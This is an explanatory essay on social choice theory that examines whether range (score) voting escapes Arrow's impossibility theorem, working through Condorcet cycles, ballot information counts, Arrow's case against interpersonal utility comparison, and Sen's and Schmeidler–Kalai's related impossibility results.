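# Range Voting, Arrow's Theorem and the Value of Information on the Ballot

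## Rankings, scores and Arrow's theorem

Social choice theory studies how a group can turn its members' preferences into a single decision. Its best-known result is the impossibility theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in a 1950 paper and a 1951 book. The theorem concerns rules in which each voter ranks the candidates from best to worst and the rule combines these rankings into one collective ranking. Arrow showed that no such rule can meet all of a handful of conditions that look modest individually. In range voting, also called score voting, each voter gives every candidate a score on a fixed scale, such as 0 to 9, and the candidate with the highest total wins. Unlike rankings, scores can express strength of preference, so range voting falls outside the theorem as Arrow stated it. Economists, philosophers and voting reformers still disagree about how much this matters.

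"Candidates" here can be people running for office, but also policies, budgets or anything else a group has to choose among.

### The Condorcet cycle

The trouble with rankings was known long before Arrow. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published an example in which majority rule gives contradictory results. Three voters and three candidates are enough to produce the contradiction.

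| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

In head-to-head votes, A beats B by two votes to one, because voters 1 and 3 prefer A. B beats C by the same margin, because voters 1 and 2 prefer B. But C also beats A, because voters 2 and 3 prefer C. The majority's preferences therefore form a cycle, even though each voter's ranking is consistent. Whichever candidate wins, two of the three voters would have preferred the same rival.

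Suppose majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. A committee that votes on two options at a time and drops the loser will still reach a winner, but the order of the votes determines which option wins. If A meets B first, C wins. If B meets C first, A wins, and if A meets C first, B wins. In his 1950 paper *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*, Arrow thought that the United States Congress had recently shown this pattern in pure form when choosing among no federal aid to schools, aid to public schools only, and aid to both public and parochial schools.

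A candidate who beats every other in one-to-one majority contests is a Condorcet winner. The cycle has no Condorcet winner, but many elections do. Not everyone agrees that such a candidate should win, though the idea is intuitively appealing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* traces the dispute to Condorcet and his contemporary Jean-Charles de Borda, whose rival method gives candidates points for their place on each voter's list and adds them up.

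### Arrow's conditions

Condorcet, Borda and their successors studied the properties of particular voting methods. Arrow instead began with properties that a method ought to have and asked which methods have them.

Let X be the set of candidates, and number the voters 1 to n. Write x Rᵢ y when voter i likes x at least as much as y, and x Pᵢ y when voter i strictly prefers x. Each Rᵢ is a weak ordering, which means that it covers every pair of candidates, allows ties, and is transitive, so if x Rᵢ y and y Rᵢ z, then x Rᵢ z. A profile ⟨R₁, …, Rₙ⟩ lists one ordering for each voter. The rule f turns a profile into a collective relation R, whose strict part is P. The conditions below follow the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), which gives them in their now-standard form.

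- Unrestricted domain: the rule returns a result whatever the voters' rankings turn out to be. In symbols, f is defined for every list ⟨R₁, …, Rₙ⟩ of weak orderings of X.
- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle. In symbols, f⟨Rᵢ⟩ is a weak ordering of X for every profile.
- Weak Pareto: if every voter strictly prefers x to y, the collective ranking puts x above y. In symbols, if x Pᵢ y for all i, then x P y.
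- Non-dictatorship: there is no voter whose strict preferences always prevail. In symbols, there is no k such that, for every profile and every x and y, x Pₖ y implies x P y.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the collective order of x and y depends only on how voters rank those two. In symbols, if ⟨Rᵢ⟩|{x, y} = ⟨R′ᵢ⟩|{x, y}, then f⟨Rᵢ⟩|{x, y} = f⟨R′ᵢ⟩|{x, y}, where the bar means "cut down to x and y alone".

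Arrow's theorem is that no rule meets all five conditions when there are more than two candidates. With two candidates, simple majority rule meets them all.

Arrow's 1950 list of conditions was slightly different. Instead of weak Pareto, it required that a candidate who rises in voters' rankings must not fall in the collective ranking, and that no pair of candidates may have its order fixed in advance. Together with independence, these two conditions imply weak Pareto.

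For each condition on the modern list, some rule meets the other four. Pairwise majority voting fails only social ordering, as the cycle shows. A rule that copies voter 1's list every time fails only non-dictatorship. A rule that returns the same ranking regardless of the votes fails weak Pareto. Borda's method fails independence. Suppose three voters rank four candidates, with 4 points for a first place, 3 for a second, 2 for a third and 1 for a last. Voter 1 has the order ABCD, and voters 2 and 3 both have BACD, so B leads A by 11 points to 10. If voter 1 moves B from second place to last, B drops to 9 points and A takes the lead, although no voter has changed their order of A and B.

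Unrestricted domain is perhaps the easiest condition to give up. Suppose that every voter has a favourite point on a common line, such as left to right in politics, and likes candidates less the further they lie from it in either direction. Duncan Black, a Scottish economist, proved in 1948 that with an odd number of voters majority rule then never cycles, and the top candidate is the middle voter's favourite. Arrow's theorem rules out a method if it fails on even one profile, so it doesn't contradict Black's result or show how often a method fails.

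The independence condition has caused the most confusion, and Arrow was responsible for some of it. He motivated it with the example of a candidate who dies after the poll, arguing that the name should be struck from every list and that the choice among the remaining candidates should depend only on how voters ranked them. His numerical example also removes a candidate. Two voters rank four candidates x, y, z, w and a third ranks them z, w, x, y. With points of 4, 3, 2 and 1, x wins. If y is removed, x ties with z, even though every voter ranks y below x. In both examples the list of candidates shrinks while voters' opinions stay the same, but the formal condition concerns changes in opinions about the other candidates when the list is fixed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, scholars have argued at length over whether Arrow confused two different requirements. The difference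 matters for range voting because removing a candidate leaves the other totals unchanged, provided that voters would not have scored the remaining candidates differently without that candidate.

### Four ballots

A voting rule consists of a ballot, which determines what voters can report, and a count, which turns the reports into a winner. In plurality voting, each voter names one candidate, and the candidate named most often wins. In Borda voting, each voter ranks all the candidates, and the count converts the rankings into equally spaced points, as in the example above. In approval voting, each voter marks as many candidates as they like, and the candidate with the most marks wins. In range voting, each voter scores every candidate.

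In *Range voting*, the American mathematician Warren D. Smith (2000), a leading advocate of the method, describes plurality, Borda, approval and range voting in the same way. A vote is a list of numbers, one for each candidate, and the count adds the lists. The rules differ only in which lists they allow. Plurality allows a single 1 and the rest 0s. Borda allows any ordering of c − 1, c − 2, …, 1, 0, where c is the number of candidates. Approval allows any list of +1s and −1s, and range voting allows any numbers from −1 to +1. Geometrically, the range ballots fill a cube and the approval ballots are its corners, so approval voting is range voting restricted to the two extreme scores.

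Practical versions of range voting use whole numbers. The sample ballot that Smith (2007) showed to Colorado legislators in *Range Voting versus other voting systems* runs from 0 to 9 and includes an X for "no opinion". Because voters can mark X instead of giving a score, the rules must specify whether to rank candidates by total or average score. In his worked example, four voters give Amy 9, 9, 8 and 6, and Bob 6, 9, 0 and 1, while Cal gets 0, 7, 8 and one X. Amy wins either way. Bob comes second by total, with 16 to Cal's 15, but Cal comes second by average, with 5 to Bob's 4. The two methods always agree if every voter scores every candidate.

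Range voting can fail to elect a Condorcet winner. Suppose that 51 voters score A at 9, B at 8 and C at 0, while 49 voters score B at 9, C at 5 and A at 0. A beats each rival by 51 votes to 49, but the totals are 459 for A, 849 for B and 245 for C, so B wins. Smith regards this as the right result, because 51 people lose a little and 49 gain a lot. A supporter of Condorcet's criterion would say it defeats the majority. Smith also points out that the conflict depends on how the paired contests are run. If they also go by total scores, the range winner beats every rival by definition. The conflict arises only when each voter counts for one in each pair, however strong the preference.

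### Counting what a ballot can carry

One way to compare types of ballot is to count how many different ballots a voter could cast. *Efficient and Thrifty Voting by Any Means Necessary*, a 2019 computer science paper by Mandal, Procaccia and colleagues, expresses this count in bits, using the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible ballots. Choosing between two ballots takes one bit, among four takes two, and among eight takes three. For m candidates, the paper gives m possible plurality ballots, 2ᵐ approval ballots and m! strict rankings (m × (m − 1) × … × 1). The same reasoning gives 10ᵐ ballots for scores from 0 to 9. With five candidates, there are 5 possible plurality ballots (about 2.3 bits), 32 approval ballots (5 bits), 120 strict rankings (about 6.9 bits) and 100,000 score ballots (about 16.6 bits).

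| Ballot | Possible ballots | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 5 | 2.3 |
| Approval | 32 | 5.0 |
| Strict ranking | 120 | 6.9 |
| Scores from 0 to 9 | 100,000 | 16.6 |

Arrow allows ties in rankings, which raises the 120 to 541, or 9.1 bits. That is still far short of the score ballot.

A score ballot does not always contain a strict ranking, however. Ranking five candidates strictly takes five different scores, so on a scale with four levels at least two candidates must tie. In general, a scale can express every strict ranking only if it has at least as many levels as there are candidates. Approval voting has two levels, so it cannot do this with three or more candidates. If the number of levels equals the number of candidates, a strict ranking leaves no room to show strength of preference. On a scale from 0 to 4, for example, the only way to rank five candidates strictly is to score them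 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, which is a Borda ballot. With more levels, a voter can rank the candidates strictly and also show strength of preference. On a scale from 0 to 9, each strict ranking of five candidates can be expressed in 252 ways, some with the top two scores close together and others with them far apart.

Two ballots that can carry a similar number of bits can record quite different information. With three candidates there are eight approval ballots and only six strict rankings, though few people would call approval more detailed. You can't tell from a ranking of A over B over C whether the voter finds B acceptable, or from an approval of A and B which of them the voter prefers. Smith's slides rate rankings as more expressive than approval ballots, but partly qualify this because rankings omit strength of preference. Counting bits also fails for the continuous scale in Smith's original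 definition because, as Mandal and colleagues observe, asking a voter for even one real number takes infinitely many bits.

### The theorem with scores in place of rankings

Arrow's impossibility disappears if his five conditions are restated so that each voter submits scores instead of an ordering, because range voting then meets all five. It returns a result for any set of ballots. The result is always a ranking, because numerical totals cannot form a cycle. If every voter scores x above y, x has the higher total. There is no dictator, because a voter who gives x one point more than y can be outweighed by another who gives y nine points and x none. The order of x and y depends only on the scores for x and y. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that the same conditions hold for a rule that ranks candidates by their median grade, at least for an odd number of voters.

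Independence holds in the rewritten version only because "the same opinions about x and y" now means the same scores, not just the same order. Suppose two voters score A at 9 and B at 8, and a third scores A at 0 and B at 9. B wins by 25 to 18. If the first two lower B to 1, A wins by 18 to 11, even though all three voters still rank A and B as before. Someone who thinks only rankings are meaningful will find this reversal arbitrary, while someone who takes the scores seriously will see that two voters have learned something bad about B. Arrow took the first view because he saw no sense in weighing the strength of one person's preference against another's.

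### Three meanings of "maximum information"

Advocates of range voting often praise it for collecting the most information, but social choice theory has no established axiom called "maximum information". Smith's 2000 paper lists it as a property of voting systems, meaning that voters will actually give their opinion of as many candidates as possible. He grades fifteen systems low, medium or high on this property and holds that only range voting really passes. He also proves that, within a broad class of additive rules, range voting alone gives voters the "maximum possible expressive freedom", which he measures by the volume of the set of allowed votes. Unlike the grade, this volume does not depend on how voters behave.

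A voting rule can be said to have the maximum-information property if its ballot lets each voter report how strongly they favor or oppose every candidate and its count uses all of that information. The term still combines ideas that are better kept separate.

The bit counts measure how much a ballot can express. This amount depends only on the ballot's printed form, and a finer scale always increases it.

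Adding detail to the ballot does not settle which comparisons the rule may use. The Indian economist Amartya Sen made this question precise in 1970. He represented each voter's preferences by a utility function, which assigns a number to every alternative, and asked which sets of numbers carry the same information, since a rule must return the same ranking for all of them. If only the order of each voter's own numbers has meaning, stretching or squeezing any voter's scale cannot change the result, and Arrow's theorem applies in full, even to ballots with a hundred levels. Sen also showed that the theorem still applies when the gaps within each voter's scale have meaning, unless those gaps can be compared between voters. Adding up scores assumes they can, since it counts a point from one voter the same as a point from another.

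The counting method may also discard much of what voters report. Smith's slides include an election in which eleven voters each rank six candidates, A to F. With the same ballots, plurality elects A, a runoff between the top two elects B, repeatedly eliminating the candidate with the fewest first places elects C, and Borda's points elect D, while E is the Condorcet winner. The plurality count ignores everything below first place. Scores consistent with these rankings could make any of the six, including F, the range winner.

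Range voting ignores some of the information on the ballot. Adding a point to all five of a voter's scores raises every total by one and doesn't change the result, so a ballot of 9, 7, 5, 3, 1 has the same effect as one of 8, 6, 4, 2, 0. Counting equivalent ballots once reduces the 100,000 possible ballots to 40,951, or 15.3 bits. The total also doesn't show how the scores are spread. Three voters who all give a candidate 5 produce the same 15 points as three who give 9, 6 and 0, though a group might care about the difference.

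## Arrow's 1951 argument against adding up utilities

Range voting adds one voter's points to another's. Arrow held that such sums are meaningless, so he allowed only rankings in his theory. In his 1951 book, *Social Choice and Individual Values*, he wrote that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning".

### Why Arrow admitted only rankings

Arrow starts with how economists measure one person's utility. They infer it from choices, so someone who picks x when y is also available gets a higher number for x. But many sets of numbers fit the same choices. If a person picks x over y and y over z, utilities of 1, 0.9 and 0 fit those choices, and so do 1, 0.1 and 0, or any other numbers in the same order. Arrow concluded that only the order has meaning. If the gaps between one person's numbers mean nothing, they can't be compared with the gaps between another person's, as adding up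 utilities requires.

Totals depend on those gaps. Suppose two people have utilities of 1, 0.9 and 0 for x, y and z, and a third has 0.5, 1 and 0. Then y totals 2.8 and x totals 2.5. Utilities of 1, 0.1 and 0 for the first two people would predict the same choices, but they would lower y's total to 1.2 and leave x's at 2.5, reversing the collective order of x and y.

A person's choices under risk can show how large the gaps between their utilities are. Suppose someone doesn't mind whether they get y for certain or a gamble with a 90 per cent chance of x and a 10 per cent chance of z. If x has a utility of 1 and z of 0, then y has a utility of 0.9. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern built a theory on this idea in the 1940s. Arrow set it aside because it describes one person's choices among uncertain prospects, which he thought irrelevant to social choice.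 In *The Case for Utilitarian Voting*, the Munich economist Hillinger (2005) answers that the same objection would rule out the theory of consumer choice, on which Arrow relied, because it also describes individuals. Consumer theory succeeds without measurable utility, but that implies nothing about what a group needs.

When Arrow was writing, economists were generally hostile to such comparisons. In 1932 the British economist Lionel Robbins had argued that weighing one person's gain against another's loss is a value judgment with no scientific foundation. Pearce (2021), in *Individual and Social Welfare*, blames logical positivism, the philosophical movement which held that a statement about the world has meaning only if observation can test it. Pearce argues that economists greatly harmed their subject by applying this standard to welfare without reflection. On this account, the standard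 led Arrow to impose independence on every ethical method of combining preferences and led the profession to treat his theorem as a disturbing paradox. Many then abandoned theoretical work in the area as a dead end.

However, Arrow wanted economists to go beyond unanimity. Those who avoided comparisons between people had retreated to a weaker test of whether a change could help somebody without hurting anybody. In his 1950 paper, Arrow showed how little this test settles. Abolishing a tax on one commodity and suitably redistributing income can leave everyone better off, but many redistributions would do so, and the test doesn't determine which to choose. He therefore looked for a rule that would order all the options, including those that leave some people worse off, using only individual rankings.

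### The example with z removed

The 1951 book also contains a direct argument against adding utilities. Because the zero and the unit of each person's scale are arbitrary, Arrow considered a proposal to fix them by convention, giving each person's best option 1 and the worst 0. He then applied it to the three people above.

| | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persons 1 and 2, each | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
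| Person 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| **Total with z** | **2.5** | **2.8** | **0** |
| Persons 1 and 2, each, after z leaves | 1 | 0 | |
| Person 3, after z leaves | 0 | 1 | |
| **Total without z** | **2** | **1** | |

With all three options, y wins. Everyone ranks z last, so Arrow thought that removing it should make no difference. But without z, y is the worst option for persons 1 and 2, so under the convention its utility for them falls from 0.9 to 0. For person 3 the worst option is now x, so its utility falls from 0.5 to 0. The winner changes from y to x.

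Rescaling replaces each utility u with (u − min) / (max − min), where min and max are the person's lowest and highest utilities on the current list. Removing z widens the gap between x and y from 0.1 to 1 for persons 1 and 2, but only from 0.5 to 1 for person 3. With two options left, everyone who prefers one to the other has a gap of exactly 1, so adding up the rescaled utilities gives the same result as a majority vote. The winner can therefore change when a majority mildly prefers one option and a minority strongly prefers the other.

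Like Arrow's story of the dead candidate, this example shortens the list. The rescaled sum also fails the formal independence condition, which keeps the list fixed. Suppose z stays on the list, but persons 1 and 2 come to like it as much as y, and person 3 as much as x. The utilities of x, y and z are now 1, 0.9 and 0.9 for each of the first two, and 0.5, 1 and 0.5 for the third. After rescaling they are 1, 0, 0 and 0, 1, 0. Again x beats y by 2 to 1, though nobody has changed their mind about x or y. Later writers call adding up rescaled utilities relative utilitarianism, and some have defended it by weakening independence.

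### Hillinger's fixed scale

Hillinger argues that the fault in Arrow's example lies in the rescaling, not in the addition. Suppose that the three people cast range ballots on a scale from 0 to 1 and vote sincerely. Each option's score then doesn't depend on the other options. When z is removed, the first two people still give x 1 and y 0.9, the third still gives x 0.5 and y 1, and y still wins by 2.8 to 2.5. Approval voting is also stable if voters approve every option worth more than 0.5 to them. With or without z, y has three approvals and x has two, or three if person 3 also approves an option worth exactly 0.5.

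Hillinger thinks much voting consists of judgments like a teacher's marks. A mark records how well a student has grasped the subject, whatever the teacher thinks of the student personally, and schools routinely combine marks into final grades. If a student leaves the class, nobody else's mark changes. Hillinger calls Arrow's neglect of an independent scale a "fundamental blind spot".

It is debatable whether Arrow missed the possibility or rejected it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says he overlooked scores and grades as inputs. In *Arrow's "impossibility" theorem*, Smith's advocacy group, the Center for Range Voting, reports that the writer John C. Lawrence contends Arrow briefly considered range voting and mistakenly dismissed it. Arrow's example lends Lawrence some support, since it adds up numbers between 0 and 1. But someone must recalculate those numbers whenever the list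 changes, which a range ballot does not require.

A fixed scale answers the objection about z but not Arrow's first argument, because someone who thinks that 0.9 and 0.1 describe the same person has no more reason to accept the 0.9 when it stays fixed. Hillinger replies that Robbins was denying that economists could claim scientific authority for their policy advice. In an election the voters are the final judges, so Robbins's point gives no reason to forbid adding up their scores. Hillinger also argues that nobody can avoid comparisons between people, because any decision short of unanimity has winners and losers and implies that the gains outweigh the losses.

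The second reply is weaker than the first, because a group may follow the majority to give each member an equal say, without judging whose gain is larger. On the first reply, officials can add scores as they add votes because every voter has the same scale, without claiming that one voter's 9 reflects the same intensity of feeling as another's. The total then measures points, and anyone who says that the winner does the group the most good still has to show that points track utility.

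In 1967 the economist Paul Samuelson conjectured that an impossibility theorem like Arrow's would also hold for measurable utilities. Hillinger finds this conjecture odd, but Samuelson was right in one important case, because Sen proved such a theorem for utilities that cannot be compared between people.

### Arrow's conditions with scores as the input

Once scores replace rankings, range voting meets all five of Arrow's conditions. Totals exist for any set of ballots and cannot form a cycle, so unrestricted domain and social ordering hold. To check the other three, let sᵢ(x) be the score voter i gives candidate x, a whole number from 0 to M, and suppose that every voter scores every candidate. Let S(x) be the total of x's scores. The rule places x at least as high as y when S(x) ≥ S(y).

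- Weak Pareto: S(x) − S(y) is the sum of the differences sᵢ(x) − sᵢ(y). If every voter scores x above y, every term is positive, and so is the sum. With n voters the lead is at least n points.
- Non-dictatorship: take any voter k who gives x one point and y none. Let one other voter give x none and y the full M points, and let everybody else score the two equally. If M is 2 or more, y wins. In approval voting, where M is 1, the two tie. That is enough, because a dictator's strict preference must always prevail.
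- Independence: S(x) − S(y) contains no score for any third candidate, so x and y stand in the same order in any two profiles that give them the same scores.

Range voting succeeds because the independence condition was changed. The new condition compares two profiles only when every voter gives x the same score in both, and likewise y, so it covers fewer pairs of profiles than Arrow's and is easier to meet.

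### What "escape" means

One can say that range voting escapes Arrow's theorem and still accept the proof, because the theorem covers only rules that depend on voters' rankings alone. If two profiles contain the same rankings, such a rule must return the same result for both. Under range voting, a change in scores can change the winner while every ranking stays the same.

Range voting still escapes Arrow's theorem when tied scores are forbidden, so that every ballot contains a complete ranking. Adding the scores and keeping only the order of the totals satisfies all five conditions, but the result depends on more than the rankings. The order x, y, z could come from scores of 1, 0.9, 0 or of 1, 0.1, 0. Adding scores from rankings alone requires a fixed way to convert each ranking into scores. Equal spacing gives Borda's method, which fails independence, and by Arrow's theorem any other fixed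 conversion also breaks at least one condition.

In *Arrow's "impossibility" theorem*, the Center for Range Voting complains that Arrow's definition of a voting system excludes range voting, even though voters cast ballots and the method picks a winner. It also concedes that whether range voting escapes the theorem depends on how the independence condition is worded. Several versions of the condition are equivalent for ranked ballots but not for scores, and range voting meets some of them and fails others.

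Two computer-checked proofs of Arrow's theorem from 2009 illustrate the problem. Freek Wiedijk, who wrote one of them, describes independence in English as the requirement that no individual can change the group's order of a and b by changing a preference about a third option, c. Range voting meets that requirement, but Wiedijk's formal definition makes sense only for rankings. The formal definition in the other proof, by Tobias Nipkow, is strictly stronger than Wiedijk's English version.

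Some impossibility theorems still apply to range voting. In 2004 the economist Kfir Eliaz published one that combines Arrow's theorem with a well-known result on strategic voting. One of its conditions is that if the group's order of A and B reverses between two elections with the same voters, at least one voter must have reversed their own preference between A and B. The Center admits that range voting fails this condition, because the totals can reverse when voters change only the strength of their preferences. A 2009 post on the economics blog *Marginal Revolution* said that most forms of range voting violate independence, but that readers shouldn't worry about it. The claim about independence is therefore right under Arrow's wording but wrong under the version with scores.

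### Voters who rescale

Both versions of independence restrict how the rule may use the ballots, but not what voters write on them. Hillinger's reply requires that neither the rule nor the voters adjust the scores.

In an online forum debate over this point, objectors described a voter who loves A, likes B and hates C. With all three on the ballot, the voter might give them 10, 10 and 0 to make sure C loses. With only A and B, they would give 10 and 0. Defenders of range voting replied that this breaks no condition, since Arrow requires the same result only when the ballots agree on A and B, and here they don't. The objectors answered that the group's choice between A and B still depended on whether C was running. Both sides were right, because the defenders were describing how ballots are counted, while the objectors were describing the whole election, including how voters respond to the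 list of candidates.

The same ballots also pose a problem for weak Pareto. If every voter loves A, likes B and hates C, and scores them 10, 10 and 0, then A and B tie even though everyone prefers A. Range voting still satisfies the formal condition because no voter scored A above B.

Arrow's example applies in full again when voters rescale their scores to fit the available candidates. Suppose z dies a week before the poll. If all three voters rescale their scores for the two remaining candidates, x wins by 2 to 1. If z dies the day after the poll, officials remove z and leave the other scores unchanged, so y wins by 2.8 to 2.5. Arrow defended independence in 1950 by arguing that a result should not depend on whether a candidate happened to die before or after polling day, but the result of a range election with these voters does.

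Not all three people need to rescale for x to win. If only person 1 rescales, x wins by 2.5 to 1.9. If person 3 does too, x still wins by 2 to 1.9. Partial rescaling can also be enough. With person 3's scores unchanged, x wins if persons 1 and 2 both score y below 0.75.

The reply therefore holds up best where the scale has a meaning independent of the list of candidates. A sincere voter can rank x and y the same way whether or not z is running, but cannot tell whether y deserves 0.9 or 0.5 without knowing what those numbers stand for. A teacher who marks against a syllabus has such a standard. A voter given an unlabelled scale from 0 to 9 may reasonably decide that 9 means "the best of these candidates", and will then rescale when the candidates change, with no strategic intent. Verbal grades on a ballot are meant to supply the missing standard.

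Ranking rules have a similar weakness once voters act strategically. In *A welfarist critique of social choice theory* (2015), Aki Lehtinen of the University of Helsinki argues that strategic behaviour leads to violations of every condition that could distinguish one voting rule from another. He concludes that checking rules against lists of conditions is a poor way to evaluate them, and defends comparing utility between people as legitimate in voting theory. If he is right, voters who rescale their scores are not a problem specific to range voting, and meeting Arrow's conditions on paper counts little in its favour.

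### Arrow's 2012 interview

Arrow's attitude towards adding utilities softened over the decades. He supervised the doctoral thesis of the economist John Harsanyi, who had published a defence of the practice in 1955. Hillinger notes that the 1963 edition of Arrow's book does not mention Harsanyi, although it has a new chapter on developments since 1951. But in a 1976 foreword to Harsanyi's collected papers, Arrow wrote that the early work had "dazzled" him, and he praised its defence of classical utilitarianism.

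On 6 October 2012 Arrow, then 91, discussed score ballots in a recorded conversation, which the Center for Election Science, an advocacy group, published as *Interview with Dr. Kenneth Arrow*. The Center for Range Voting, which had previously told its readers that Arrow did not like range voting, quotes him in *Nobelist Ken Arrow now endorses Score Voting*. Arrow said he was "a little inclined to think" that score systems with "maybe three or four classes" were "probably the best", and he found approval voting "a little too coarse". One reason he gave was that "scoring methods are a way of getting more information." According to the Center for Range Voting, he also agreed that his theorem does not apply to such systems.

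"Endorses" is a strong word for such hedged remarks, and Arrow did not withdraw his 1951 claim in them. He said that scores carry more information, but not that one voter's top class means the same as another's. The ballot he described was also much coarser than the 0 to 9 scales Smith favours. With three candidates and four classes, a voter can fill in the ballot in 64 ways (6 bits), compared with 13 possible rankings if ties are allowed (3.7 bits). With five candidates, four classes are too few to express a strict ranking, so Arrow's preferred ballot would record some strength of preference but lose some of the order.

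He made the recommendation "in spite of what I said about manipulation". He added that, with three or four candidates, three or four classes would greatly reduce the incentives, apparently meaning the incentives to manipulate the vote.

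## Comparing utilities between people, 1955 to 1977

Sen showed in 1970 that a voting rule cannot escape Arrow's theorem just by using ballots that record strength of preference. It must also be able to compare one person's strength of preference with another's.

### Sen's framework

Sen replaced each person's ranking Rᵢ with a utility function uᵢ, so a profile becomes a list ⟨u₁, …, uₙ⟩. The rule, which Sen called a social welfare functional, turns each profile into one collective ranking. Arrow's conditions, including independence, carry over to utility functions just as they do to scores.

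Adding up utilities would then meet all the conditions, but Sen also required the rule to give the same ranking for any two profiles that carry the same information. Similarly, 20 degrees Celsius and 68 degrees Fahrenheit are the same temperature, so conclusions about the weather should not depend on the choice of scale. Each assumption about utility determines which changes to the numbers the rule must ignore.

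Cardinal non-comparability is the assumption that the gaps on each person's own utility scale have meaning, but nothing connects one person's scale to another's. Under this assumption, we can replace uᵢ with aᵢuᵢ + bᵢ, where aᵢ is positive and both constants can differ between people. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's gambles can justify no more than this, because a person would choose the same gambles whether their scale ran from 0 to 1 or from 50 to 1,050.

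Adding utilities fails this test. Suppose person 1 has utilities of 10 for x and 0 for y, and persons 2 and 3 each have 0 for x and 4 for y. The totals are 10 for x and 8 for y, so x wins. Multiplying person 1's utilities by 0.1 and adding 5 turns (10, 0) into (6, 5). The totals become 6 for x and 13 for y, so y wins, although only the scale of person 1's utilities has changed.

### The stretching proof

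A short proof in Sen's 1970 book shows that no other rule can help by using strength of preference more carefully than addition does. Brandl and Brandt (2017) summarise the proof in *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences*.

Take any two profiles, U and V, in which every person orders x and y the same way, however much the strengths differ. Person 1 might have (10, 0) for x and y in U and (6, 5) in V. The change of units above turns one pair into the other, and a similar change exists for everybody who is not indifferent:

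aᵢ = (vᵢ(x) − vᵢ(y)) / (uᵢ(x) − uᵢ(y))

bᵢ = vᵢ(y) − aᵢuᵢ(y)

The constant aᵢ is positive because person i prefers the same option in both profiles, so the two gaps have the same sign. For someone indifferent between x and y, a shift alone is enough. U′ denotes the converted profile.

U′ differs from U only in its units, so the rule must order x and y the same way in both. U′ and V have the same numbers for x and y, so independence requires the rule to order x and y the same way in those two, and therefore in U and V. Since U and V could be any two profiles that match in how each person orders x and y, the collective order of x and y depends only on those individual orders. This is Arrow's original independence condition. The other conditions carry over unchanged, so his theorem applies when there are three or more options.

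The proof needs both assumptions. Stretching and shifting a person's scale preserves the relative position of y between z and x, so a rule could use that position to judge how much the person cares about the choice between x and y. Independence rules this out because z is a third option, and with only x and y, the rule has nothing to measure the gap against. The abstract of Dhillon and Mertens's *Relative Utilitarianism* (1999) begins with a quotation making the same point, that independence must be dropped if comparisons between people have to rest on what their preferences reveal.

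### Samuelson's conjecture

Samuelson's 1967 conjecture concerned groups that choose among lotteries, with von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities for each member and for the group. Sen's proof does not quite cover this case because it allows any utility functions, whereas the utility of a lottery must be the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by probability. For example, an even chance of x or z must have a utility halfway between those of x and z. According to Brandl and Brandt, Philippe Mongin proved in 1994 that Sen's result still holds under this restriction.

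By then Schmeidler and Kalai (1977), in *Aggregation Procedure for Cardinal Preferences*, had proved the conjecture in another form. Their rule takes a cardinal preference from each person and returns one for the group. A cardinal preference is a utility function together with all its stretched and shifted copies. The theorem assumes at least four options.

Schmeidler and Kalai's independence condition requires that if each person's preferences over the lotteries on a set of original options are the same in two profiles, the group's preferences over those lotteries are the same too. This gives a rule more freedom than Sen's argument does, because when the group compares lotteries over x, y and z, the rule can take account of how close to x each person places y. With only two options that freedom disappears, because anyone who prefers x to y, mildly or intensely, prefers the lottery with the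 better chance of x. They found that the only rules that meet their conditions copy a single person's preferences. Their conditions on the rule are weaker than those in related theorems, as Brandl and Brandt note, but Schmeidler and Kalai also require the group's preferences to satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.

Schmeidler and Kalai also assumed continuity, which means roughly that a tiny change in people's preferences should not make the group's preference jump. They reported that the conjecture fails without this assumption. Hylland (1980), in a comment on *Aggregation Procedure for Cardinal Preferences*, pointed out that the theorem doesn't need it.

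Brandl and Brandt identify one case in which voters with von Neumann–Morgenstern preferences can avoid the impossibility without comparing utilities. If each voter sorts the options into two groups and is indifferent within each group, approval voting meets Arrow's conditions, and it is the only rule treating all voters alike that does. Voters who approve both x and y, or neither, don't affect the difference between the two options' totals. So x has more approvals than y exactly when more voters prefer x to y than prefer y to x, and approval voting gives the same result as majority rule, without cycles. The result no longer holds if a voter prefers one approved option to another.

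Dropping independence doesn't remove every obstacle either. Chichilnisky (1983), in *Von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities and Cardinal Preferences*, replaced Arrow's conditions with continuity, equal treatment of voters, and the requirement that the group adopt any preference that all its members share. With finitely many options, no rule for cardinal preferences has all three properties. Rescaled addition, for example, violates continuity. Suppose one person's utilities for x, y and z are 1, 0.5 and 0, and another's are 0, 0.5 and 1. The totals are equal, so the group is indifferent. If the second person raises y to 0.51, the totals become 1, 1.01 and 1, which rescale to 0, 1 and 0, so a change of 0.01 moves the group from indifference to a full-strength preference for y. This objection matters less for elections, because the count only has to produce a winner and any rule must switch winners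 somewhere near a tie.

### What comparisons make possible

An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows what rankings miss. Peter is rich, Paul is poor, and the group could transfer some of Peter's money to Paul. Paul favours the transfer and Peter opposes it. If Peter were poor and Paul rich, their preferences about the same transfer would be the same. A rule based only on who prefers what must therefore treat the two cases alike. If the group can compare gains and losses between people, it can tell the cases apart, since the money presumably matters more to whichever man is poor.

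The two basic kinds of comparison are of levels and of units, which *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) defines in Sen's terms. A comparison of levels is about whether one person is at least as well off under y as another is under x. A comparison of units is about how large one person's gain is relative to another's. Neither can be inferred from the other, so if Ann is worse off than Bob, she could still gain either more or less than him from a change.

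Suppose that x gives Ann a utility of 1 and Bob 9, while y gives Ann 3 and Bob 5. The total is higher under x, by 10 to 8. A rule that ranks options by the utility of the worst-off person, in the spirit of the philosopher John Rawls, puts y first, because Ann is worst off in both cases and has 3 under y but only 1 under x.

If only units are comparable, each person's zero is arbitrary, so adding 10 to Ann's utilities must not change the rule's choice. The sum still favours x, by 20 to 18. But Bob is now the worst-off person under both options, with 9 under x and 5 under y, so the Rawlsian rule switches to x, which shows that it needs comparable levels.

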